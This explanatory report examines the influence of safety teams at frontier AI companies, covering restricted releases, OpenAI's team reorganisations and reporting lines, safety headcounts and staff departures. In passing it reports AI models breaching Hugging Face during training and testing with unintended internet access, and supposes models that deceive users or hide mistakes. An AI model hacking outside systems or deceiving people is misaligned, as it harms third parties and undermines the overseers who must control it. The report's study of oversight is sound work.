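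Anthropic's safety policy has also warned, since February 2026, that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards. In June, the company called for a global pause. Altman moved some way towards this view in September, when he told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. A company that holds this view may refuse to stop even when its safety team is influential, because the team may agree that stopping alone would do harm.

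Anthropic instead restricted access to Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Only selected companies, including Apple, could use the model, because it can exploit security flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). In June, Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. In September, OpenAI similarly reserved Astra's strongest cyber tools for trusted testers.

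A restricted release may be the most common result when a safety team has some influence but not enough to stop a launch. The company still earns money and learns how customers use the model, and the team keeps the most dangerous abilities away from most people. Outsiders who look only at launch dates would miss the restrictions. But restricting a model also saves scarce chips and makes the model sound impressive, so a company might do it without any pressure from its safety staff.

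### When a company launches on time

A launch without delay can mean that the staff did the safety work early enough, or that nobody checked the model properly. Two companies could both release a model on June 1, as planned, and their punctuality would not reveal any difference between their safety teams. At one company, testers might find in March that the model deceives users, engineers might retrain it in April, and a second round of tests in May might go well. At the other, testers might receive the model on May 28, and management might launch it before they have finished.

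To tell the two companies apart, outsiders would need to know when the tests took place and whether engineers changed anything because of the results. Incidents after launch are also informative, but they come late, and a careless company may be lucky for a while. Anthropic says its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, which implies that it is the company that did its work early. Its own testing incidents are some evidence against this, because a properly isolated test environment should not have had internet access.

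The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's delays. Before the Hugging Face breach, the company's monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI had to extend the monitoring hurriedly while frontier training was paused. If safety staff had persuaded management to extend it in the spring, the August pause might have been shorter or unnecessary, and outsiders would have had one less reason to think that anyone listened to safety staff.

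## Reorganised safety teams and changed reporting lines

Safety staff who want something from management, such as wider monitoring, usually have to convince their own boss first. At OpenAI, that boss has changed often. In 2023, the company gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among Superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, the team that worked on deploying models safely, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). By August 2026, OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, merged Safety Systems into its research organisation and closed two smaller teams. It was also disputing a newspaper report that Preparedness no longer existed.

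| Date | Team | Where the work went | Who led it next, and that person's boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | The wider research organisation | John Schulman, a cofounder; boss unclear |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Economic research to the chief economist, the rest to unnamed teams | Ronnie Chatterji for economic research; boss unclear |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Unnamed teams | OpenAI named no successor |
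| July 2026 | Safety Systems (merged) | A combined research and safety organisation | Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness (disputed) | Separate leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | The leads report to Jain |

### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI folded its Superalignment team into its wider research organisation within days of the team's leaders resigning (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Schulman, who then led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. The merger probably reduced the researchers' independence less than it seems, because the vice president of research had already been turning down their requests for chips. But once they were spread across a larger organisation, they no longer had a shared budget to compare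 with what OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team studied how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that the team's economists moved under Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and that Brundage did not say where the other staff were going. OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years while hiring senior policy staff from government and politics.

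The AGI Readiness team had no known part in approving releases, so its closure is weak evidence about who could stop one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI closed the team because it no longer wanted the work or because Brundage was hard to replace. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified at the Musk trial in spring 2026 that other teams were doing some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness, though "some" could mean most of it or very little.

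When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in September 2024, he said its head, Joshua Achiam, would work across the whole company and report directly to him, alongside the heads of research and security, according to a copy of the message on Coinlive. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team sixteen months later and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", to study how AI might change society. OpenAI called the change routine and did not say which teams the others had joined or whom they now reported to, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

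The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor. That seems wrong, because the team existed to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and its seven members could hardly have taken over a large technical research programme. Achiam could speak directly to Altman, the chief executive, but he had no model tests to report and no known right to review a launch. OpenAI closed the team despite this direct access.

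### Safety moves into research

Altman also oversaw OpenAI's safety and security teams directly until March 2026. The Information reported that he then told staff he was giving this up to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres.

In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to a memo obtained by Zeff, then writing for Wired. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese.

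Chen has reported to Altman since 2024. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint. This is consistent with Chen having announced Glaese's new role. If so, there are now two managers between the head of safety systems and the chief executive. Before March there may have been none, although the phrase "direct oversight" does not rule out a deputy.

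Jain's interim title could have weakened her further for a time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was still looking for a permanent head. An interim head has an extra reason not to annoy the executives who will fill the permanent job. By mid-August, OpenAI's spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", without "interim".

That summer OpenAI also changed who ran its applications business and its sales, while preparing to sell shares to the public. It may therefore have moved its safety teams as part of a wider reorganisation, without having formed any particular view of them. Even so, management could put the main safety organisation under a new boss by memo, and no outside body is known to have had a say.

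### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models hacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

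"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

Two outlets that had repeated the story handled the denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Engadget does not say where that understanding came from, and if it came from OpenAI, the apology is not independent support for the denial. The Next Web added the denial to its article but left the original text in place, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

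Both sides accept that the work continues and that OpenAI has divided it by subject, and nobody seems to dispute that Scandinaro lost his leadership role. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic only in February. The Next Web reports that he stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether the people doing this work still formed a team, but they were probably describing the same change. The Financial Times reported that these people were in existing teams. OpenAI insisted that the Preparedness team still existed, but its statement did not name a head, give the team's size or explain whether its members shared a budget. If a team's members are still listed under its name in the staff directory but no longer have a leader of their own, a company can truthfully say that the team exists and a newspaper can reasonably call it disbanded.

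OpenAI appears to have spread its preparedness work across several teams and later partly recentralised it. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the work was already spread out in this way. OpenAI later advertised for a new head of preparedness and hired Scandinaro, and Kolter still listed a preparedness team separately from Safety Systems when he testified in spring 2026.

A statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports the Financial Times's account. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He would have had little integration to defend if only one manager had changed jobs, but he may have been talking about the larger merger earlier in July.

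The SAG judges whether a model has reached a critical threshold, whoever runs the tests, so The Next Web is not quite right that a named team used to own that judgement. Its other claim, that no single team now has the whole picture, is a more serious concern. Suppose a new model is good at finding software flaws, but not good enough to alarm the cybersecurity lead, and can run its own experiments for days, but not well enough to alarm the self-improvement lead. Both leads can honestly report that it is below the threshold. A head of preparedness would have been responsible for asking whether a model that can do both is more dangerous than either report suggests. Without one, Jain or the SAG has to think of the question, and Jain also runs the rest of the safety work.

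The specialists may also have gained a shorter reporting line. The 2025 job advertisement placed the head of preparedness inside Safety Systems, so removing that post would put the three leads one step closer to Jain.

Even by OpenAI's account, the team's head left the post about five months after he arrived, and earlier heads had also left quickly. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job the following spring to work on healthcare as a self-described intern. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is roughly right, the team's influence depended on who led it, and each new head had to rebuild that influence.

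OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in early August, about a week after the team reportedly ended. The company could evidently still act on a dangerous finding without a separate head of preparedness. But much of the testing behind the restriction may have happened while Scandinaro was still in charge, so the timing does not show that the new arrangement works as well as the old one.

### Whether safety staff should work inside research

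In his July memo, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that integration would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

The argument for placing safety staff alongside researchers is reasonable. A separate team that receives a finished model a week before launch can do little except approve it or cause a crisis. Safety staff who sit with the researchers might notice during training that a new reward is teaching the model to lie, and the researchers could change the reward that week without postponing anything. The Next Web adds that people can file warnings with a central safety office and then forget them, and that many security departments have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for this reason.

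Separate teams can also come to dislike each other. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that keeping the team apart from other researchers may have been a mistake, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who see the safety team as an opponent may stop telling it about problems.

The main objection is that a reviewer inside research answers to the person whose work she reviews. Chen's job since 2025 has been to "push the frontier in capability and safety", according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*. Glaese's new title covers the same two aims. Suppose a tester finds that a model hides its mistakes, and she asks for three more weeks. If her boss is also responsible for finishing the model, he can decide that one week is enough, and the disagreement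 may end there. If she worked in a separate division, the two division heads would have to take the dispute to the chief executive, who would at least know about it.

A safety team member's boss influences her pay, her promotion and her next project. Even if he never threatens her, this influence may lead her to ask for two weeks when she thinks she needs three.

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that moving a safety team under a better-informed boss can reduce its influence, even if the boss wishes it well. If the team informs itself about 80 percent of launches and a busy boss checks only 10 percent, the team decides 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of them. If the team instead reports to a research executive who understands the tests, is involved every day and examines half the launches, its share falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent. These figures are invented, and an executive who understands a warning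 may also be quicker to accept it.

OpenAI can partly answer the objection, because the SAG still sends its recommendation to the chief executive or his delegate, whatever the reporting lines. However, management appoints the group, and some of its members may work under Glaese and Chen. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. The group's terms last one year, so she may have handed over the chair before she left.

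A separate safety division would not be fully independent either, since its head would still report to a chief executive who wants to launch products. The choice of structure determines where disputes get settled and how many people hear about them.

Integration probably works better for faults that researchers can correct before the launch date, and separation for faults that can only be fixed by delaying the launch. A company could have both by placing most of its safety staff in research and keeping a small group outside it for the final review. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 in September, which Jain explained about two months after the merger, shows that a merged organisation can still hold a model back. But this is only one case, and bad publicity had made caution easier that month.

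### Reporting lines at other companies

Anthropic also combined senior research and safety roles in 2024, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, became Responsible Scaling Officer as well. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic that May, TechCrunch wrote that he would report to Kaplan. The objection to OpenAI's merger therefore applies to Anthropic too, although Kaplan, as a cofounder, presumably answers directly to the chief executive. In 2025, at least one group, the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, was instead in the policy division under another cofounder, Jack Clark, so its testers did not work for the people who trained the models. It is unclear which of these reporting lines survived Anthropic's changes in 2026.

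In 2024, Anca Dragan led a safety and alignment organisation at Google DeepMind that included both long-term research and safety training for the Gemini models. Shane Legg was the executive sponsor of the company's AGI safety team. A sponsor can speak up for a team among senior executives but is not necessarily its manager, and Google DeepMind does not seem to have said publicly whom Dragan reported to. Because Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a warning from its safety staff may have to pass through Google's management before it reaches Alphabet's board.

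In late 2023, more than two years before OpenAI's merger, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. In early 2026, Summer Yue led alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's most capable models. It is unclear who she reports to or whether she has a route to the board.

Even less is known about xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has advised the company since 2023. He may have had easier access to Elon Musk than many employees did, but an outside adviser manages no staff and has no place in the company's reporting lines. It is unclear who xAI's most senior safety manager is, whom that person reports to, and whether they have access to the board.

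These gaps make it unwise to rank the companies. OpenAI's reporting lines are better known largely because journalists obtained its memos. Its rivals may have moved their safety teams just as often without outsiders noticing.

### Distance, independence and access to the board

A safety leader can be close to the chief executive on an organisation chart but still be subject to product deadlines and have no access to the board, although people often treat a high position as a single advantage.

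Distance from the chief executive matters because every manager in between can soften or withhold a warning. If each manager passed on four out of five unwelcome warnings, 64 percent of Jain's would reach Altman through Glaese and Chen. For the cybersecurity lead, whose warnings must also go through Jain, the figure would be 51 percent. The four-in-five rate is invented, and people also talk outside the official reporting lines. Achiam reported directly to Altman but had little to warn about that could stop a launch.

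A safety leader's independence from product deadlines depends on what their boss loses when a launch is delayed. A safety head who reports to the head of product may lose most arguments about dates despite being two steps from the chief executive, while one four steps down in the legal department may find it easier to object. An organisation chart shows the boss's title, which is a useful clue, but not the boss's targets or bonus. OpenAI has not said whether Glaese's or Chen's pay depends on releasing models on time.

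Organisation charts often do not show who has access to the board. For a few months in 2024, some of OpenAI's safety leaders had unusually direct access. Mądry, Schulman and Lilian Weng, then the head of safety systems, were original members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), along with Altman and other directors. The committee now consists only of directors of the nonprofit. This change made it more independent of management but removed the people who knew the test results.

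The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and can follow those results. Safety staff may find it easier to explain a technical worry to him than to a director with a business background, but they still need a way to reach him. At some banks, the chief risk officer reports to the board as well as to the chief executive. OpenAI has not said whether Jain can take a concern to the SSC without asking Glaese, Chen or Altman first.

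## Counting safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

A safety head with direct access to the board still needs people to test the models. None of the five companies seems to regularly publish the size of its safety staff, though this should be fairly easy to establish. Outsiders have to rely on a former employee's estimate, one witness's court testimony, a research team's growth rates, anonymous sources and a few questionnaire answers.

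### OpenAI: 16, 30 or 200

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported the best-known estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He had quit in April but still had friends doing this work at the company, so he was probably counting from memory and conversations, not from a staff list. The article names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. If all ten were among the original 30, they account for all but about four of the departures, which makes the estimate plausible.

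Kokotajlo was estimating how many of the original group remained, not the size of the team before and after. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers that summer, his figure would still have been 16 out of 30. Losing nearly half of an experienced group is serious even if the company replaces the people who left, because newcomers have less standing to argue with management.

Kokotajlo also left out people who worked mainly on the safety of existing models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record but does not seem to have offered a different number.

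Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified at the Musk trial in spring 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he described teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, investigations, and the written rules for how models should behave.

Most of the twelvefold difference between the two figures, which are less than two years apart, probably comes from how safety staff were defined rather than from growth at OpenAI. Kokotajlo's 16 people could all be among Kolter's 200, as 8 percent of the total. Kolter was under oath and had reason to be careful, but it is unclear how he arrived at his figure.

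### Google DeepMind: growth without a headcount

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39 percent the previous year and by 37 percent so far that year, which means it had nearly doubled (1.39 × 1.37 is about 1.9). When a reader asked about the team's size, one researcher replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. Even the higher number left out people working on the safety of current products.

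If the same boundary applies throughout, the team had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023 and then gained between 14 and 24. Switching from the narrowest boundary to the widest would add 67 percent to the headcount, more than either period of growth did. The growth rates are therefore more reliable than the headcount, as long as the researchers used one boundary to calculate them.

The team's next major update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), came almost two years later and gives neither a headcount nor a growth rate. Shah and Farquhar explain that their team used to do much of the company's frontier safety work, such as assessing severe risks, but that many teams across Google now share it. Counting only the original team would miss most of the people doing this work, but counting everyone involved would include engineers who may spend one day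 a month on safety.

### xAI: four people or fewer

xAI's count is the smallest and probably the most reliable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sent companies a questionnaire in 2025. In the answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI reported three full-time "AI safety engineers", who did long-term research as well as work on safety filters, and one person in product safety.

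Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, cite two anonymous sources who said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions, but the company had itself reported almost the same number in its earlier survey answer.

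It is less clear what happened to the team afterwards. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a Verge article from February 2026, a former employee said that xAI had let its safety team go and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Musk had just published a new organisation chart with four product areas and no safety team, but a chart that broad could easily omit a team of three, so it does not confirm the former employee's account. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* repeats the Verge's reporting, so it is not a second source.

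CryptoRank's *Everyone’s job is safety* reports that Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". He said that Tesla and SpaceX make very safe cars and rockets without large independent safety departments, and that such departments are often "fake" and exist to "assuage the concerns of outsiders". A company can hire safety staff for show, as he suggests, but if everyone is responsible for safety, nobody may be assigned to spend weeks testing whether a new model helps people make weapons. xAI itself had listed specialists for such work the year before.

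Siddiqui et al. also found that xAI had started recruiting more safety staff after its chatbot, Grok, produced many sexualised images of real people in January 2026. No later headcount seems to be public. In July, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company had not answered that year's survey, so they could have missed recent hires.

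### Who counts as safety staff

The figures differ so much partly because "safety" can include alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), content moderation, security and policy work.

Suppose an invented company has 2,000 employees, including the following groups.

| Group | Staff | Running total | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 25 | 25 | 1.25% |
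| Tests for dangerous abilities | 15 | 40 | 2% |
| Red-teaming | 20 | 60 | 3% |
| Filters and monitoring | 50 | 110 | 5.5% |
| Policy | 30 | 140 | 7% |
| Security | 60 | 200 | 10% |
| Content moderation | 100 | 300 | 15% |

A critic who counts only the first two groups and a company that counts all seven can both truthfully report the share of staff working on safety, the critic as 2 percent and the company as 15 percent. If the company moved its moderators to an outside contractor, its figure would fall to about 10.5 percent (200 out of 1,900), although the same people would still be reviewing the same material.

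Job titles alone don't show who should count as safety staff, because "safety" covers different kinds of work. xAI's job advertisement *Manager, Safety Operations* describes shift work in Texas that may involve exposure to pornography and violent threats. Most of this work is probably content review, which matters to users but is unlikely to show whether the next model can hack a bank. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an outside directory of safety research, lists teams that try to understand the inner workings of models alongside one whose tasks include banning accounts.

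Temporary transfers further complicate headcounts. If Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work in 2026, as 北京商报 reported, its safety staff grew within weeks by several times the 2024 size of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. But some of those engineers may have worked on ordinary reliability, and all of them may have since returned to their products.

The most useful definition for judging authority over releases is probably the narrow one plus red-teamers and the staff who test safeguards, because these people produce the evidence that launch decisions depend on. A wider count is better for judging how much a company spends on preventing harm of all kinds.

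### Why a growing team can lose ground

A growth rate can also make a safety team look stronger than it is. If the invented company's team of 40 researchers and testers grew at the two rates Google DeepMind's team reported, it would have about 76 people. But if the whole company grew from 2,000 to 8,000 employees in the same period, the team's share of staff would fall from 2 percent to just under 1 percent.

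The comparison is hard for Google DeepMind even with full staff records. Google formed the company in April 2023 by combining DeepMind with its Brain research team, so total headcount jumped that year for reasons unrelated to hiring.

The number of models to check may matter more than the number of colleagues. If the invented company went from 4 releases a year to 12, it would have about six researchers and testers per release instead of ten, even though the team had grown. Automated tests could make up for some of that drop. A larger team also needs more chips, and OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get enough for the people it already had.

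### Large teams that nobody has to heed

These counts do not show whether management acts on safety staff's advice. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members when Fortune (2025) described its power to halt releases, while the roughly 200 people in Kolter's count have no known right to stop a release.

Safety teams at Musk's social network, X, repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. In December 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, nevertheless built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. The wave of sexualised images followed within weeks. X had enough staff to recognise the danger, but they could not get management to act on their warnings.

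### Why a very low count is more informative

A count can still show that a team is too small to do its job. Suppose checking one major model takes four specialists four weeks, with one each for biology, hacking, loss of control and safeguards. That is 16 person-weeks per model, so a company that releases ten such models a year needs 160 person-weeks, or between three and four people who do nothing else.

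The four people xAI reported in 2025 could just about check all ten models fully, but they would have hardly any time left for research, filters or emergencies. A team of two could fully check only five or six, and would have nothing to tell the chief executive about the rest even if he trusted it completely. The Post's sources also said that X's safety teams had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns.

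A very small safety staff is stronger evidence of a weak safety team than a large staff is of a strong one, because a company can more easily hire a hundred people and ignore them than review its models properly with three. Some invented rates illustrate the difference. Suppose that 1 in 100 frontier AI companies with a strong safety team has fewer than five safety staff, compared with 20 in 100 of those with a weak team. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, so an observer who had thought strong and weak teams equally likely should now put the chance of a strong team at about 5 percent. Suppose also that 60 in 100 companies with strong teams have more than 100 safety staff, compared with 40 in 100 of those with weak teams. That ratio is 1.5, which raises the chance of a strong team from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

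A small company could lower the minimum number of safety staff it needs by paying outside evaluators. xAI's safety framework also relied on fixed test scores, which software can largely calculate. But an employee still has to choose the tests, notice when a result looks wrong and explain it to management before the launch.

### What the scorecards ask

The Future of Life Institute asks companies about teams that focus mainly on technical AI safety research. For each team, it asks for a name, a description and the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Companies must count each person only once, under their main team, and separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. These rules prevent some of the double counting that a company could use to look better.

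The rule also leaves out people who work on safety but whose main team does something else. If 50 such engineers each spend one day a week on safety, they do the work of ten full-time employees but add nothing to the count. This is a growing problem for a company like Google, which has spread safety work across many teams.

In summer 2025, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI returned the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to the institute, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. Only xAI gave staff numbers. OpenAI wrote that it had multiple safety teams, and Zhipu called the matter confidential. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety capacity, although the company had not provided a headcount that would show the size of the loss.

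Participation improved that winter, when five of the eight graded companies took part (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). xAI responded to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2025) request for comment on the published results with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated reply.

Five of the nine companies responded to the 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Only Z.ai gave a number of staff, "10+", and all of them worked on immediate product safety. Anthropic listed teams for alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards, and Meta named two teams, but neither gave team sizes. Google DeepMind seems to have left the staffing question blank.

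OpenAI again gave no total, but it listed eight groups and projects and named two leaders. One of the leaders, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure in the month the index came out. The first team listed was Preparedness, whose existence was soon disputed. A list of team names can go out of date within weeks, and it does not show how many people are on each team.

The institute already asks how long outside evaluators had access to a model before its release. It could also ask how many of a company's own staff tested its latest model, and for how many weeks. The answers would depend less on what the company calls a safety team, and would show whether staff had time to finish the tests before management decided whether to release the model.

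## Resignations and dismissals of safety staff

A safety team's headcount stays the same when a newcomer replaces a veteran who quits, even if the veteran was the only person who could persuade management to postpone a launch. Her reasons for leaving may also show whether management still listened to her. Most of the known examples come from OpenAI, mainly two resignations in May 2024, four departures in summer 2026 and three dismissals in October 2026.

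### Two farewells from one team

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Goldman and Kahn report that Sutskever expressed confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only "I resigned", but a few days later he added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for a long time before reaching a "breaking point".

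Leike's statement is better evidence about the team than Sutskever's friendly message. It fits the accounts of refused requests for computing power, and he criticised a company in which he probably still held shares. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier and never went back to work, so he had good reason to leave on friendly terms. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, a company devoted entirely to building superintelligence safely. He would have had less reason to start it if he had been fully confident in OpenAI.

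Fortune (2024) connected the two departures with those of William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo earlier that year. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He thought OpenAI was marginalizing people who worked on AGI safety, but said he could not speak for everyone who had left.

Some departing staff gave different reasons. John Schulman, who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. Miles Brundage, who left in October, complained of growing limits on what he could publish. According to Fortune, he also expected to be more convincing from outside, because people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. Altman had commented on a draft of his farewell post, which suggests he was not on hostile terms with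 management.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced his exit from OpenAI in January 2025, said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He mainly blamed the race between companies, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that even a company that wants to be responsible has to hurry if its rivals cut corners. Adler could have left for that reason even if OpenAI's safety team had been able to veto any launch.

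### The exit agreements that kept people quiet

For years, departing OpenAI employees had a financial reason not to criticize the company. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement that barred them from disparaging the company for life and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth.

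OpenAI could also pressure former employees by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell them only when the company organised a sale. Former employees who kept their shares could still worry about never being able to sell them.

Because of these terms, a departing researcher's silence before May 2024 is almost worthless as evidence of whether they were content, since anyone with complaints could lose a fortune by voicing them. Public criticism was unusually informative because the critic had to care more about speaking than about the money. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, is the clearest example.

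Altman apologised soon after Piper's article appeared. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would not cancel their vested shares.

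Former staff have since criticised OpenAI more openly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and several of the twelve, including Adler and Kokotajlo, also signed a public letter opposing its restructuring plans, as Fortune reported.

The change did not end departing employees' duty of confidentiality, which still covers the details of launch disputes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has made one exception since January 2026, protecting safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The exception does not cover reports to journalists, so outsiders may still hear complaints without the supporting details.

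### Four departures in summer 2026

Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar had left OpenAI by August 2026. Axios named the four as significant departures but did not say why they left. None of them seems to have publicly attributed their departure to a dispute over safety.

Heidecke and Agarwal are the most relevant to authority over releases, because Heidecke ran Safety Systems and Agarwal had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. Bakalar stayed for less than a year, and neither she nor Achiam had a known part in approving launches. Counting four lost safety leaders therefore probably overstates how much the release process changed.

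Heidecke left the same week that OpenAI placed the safety teams under its research organisation. He may have objected to the new structure, or management may have reorganised partly because he was already leaving. He had also been in the job for two years, a fairly normal term for an OpenAI executive. His predecessor, Lilian Weng, later joined Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, according to The Next Web.

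Business Insider listed eight leaders who had left OpenAI's safety teams in recent years. The list includes only safety staff, so it doesn't show whether they leave more often than other leaders. In April 2026, OpenAI lost its product chief, the head of its video product Sora and the technology chief of its business division on a single day, which suggests that turnover may be high among its executives in general.

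### Whom OpenAI has dismissed, and why

A resignation can show how much influence an employee thinks they have, whereas a dismissal is management's decision, and the stated reason may be a pretext. In each known dismissal, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety, and most of the people dismissed dispute the reason given.

| Date | Person | OpenAI's stated reason | The person's account |
|---|---|---|---|
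| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Leaking information | The leak was a harmless document, and the real cause was a memo to the board |
| April 2024 | Pavel Izmailov | Leaking information | No detailed public account |
| Early 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister | Discrimination against a male employee | The accusation is false |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI told him it was about how he communicated with METR |
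| October 2026 | Jasmine Wang | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI told her it was about access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove |
| October 2026 | Mikita Balesni | Mishandling sensitive information | He had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests |

The Information first reported the 2024 dismissals, relying on one person with knowledge of the situation. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment and was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning but had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback.

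Aschenbrenner also said that he had earlier sent the board a memo, after a security incident, arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its secrets from spies, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI asked him about his views on safety and about the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company before dismissing him. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him and not just warning him. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

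If his account is accurate, management punished an employee for informing the directors who were supposed to supervise it, which is strong evidence that the team lacked authority. But he is the only source for the quoted remark, and OpenAI has not published its own record of the conversation.

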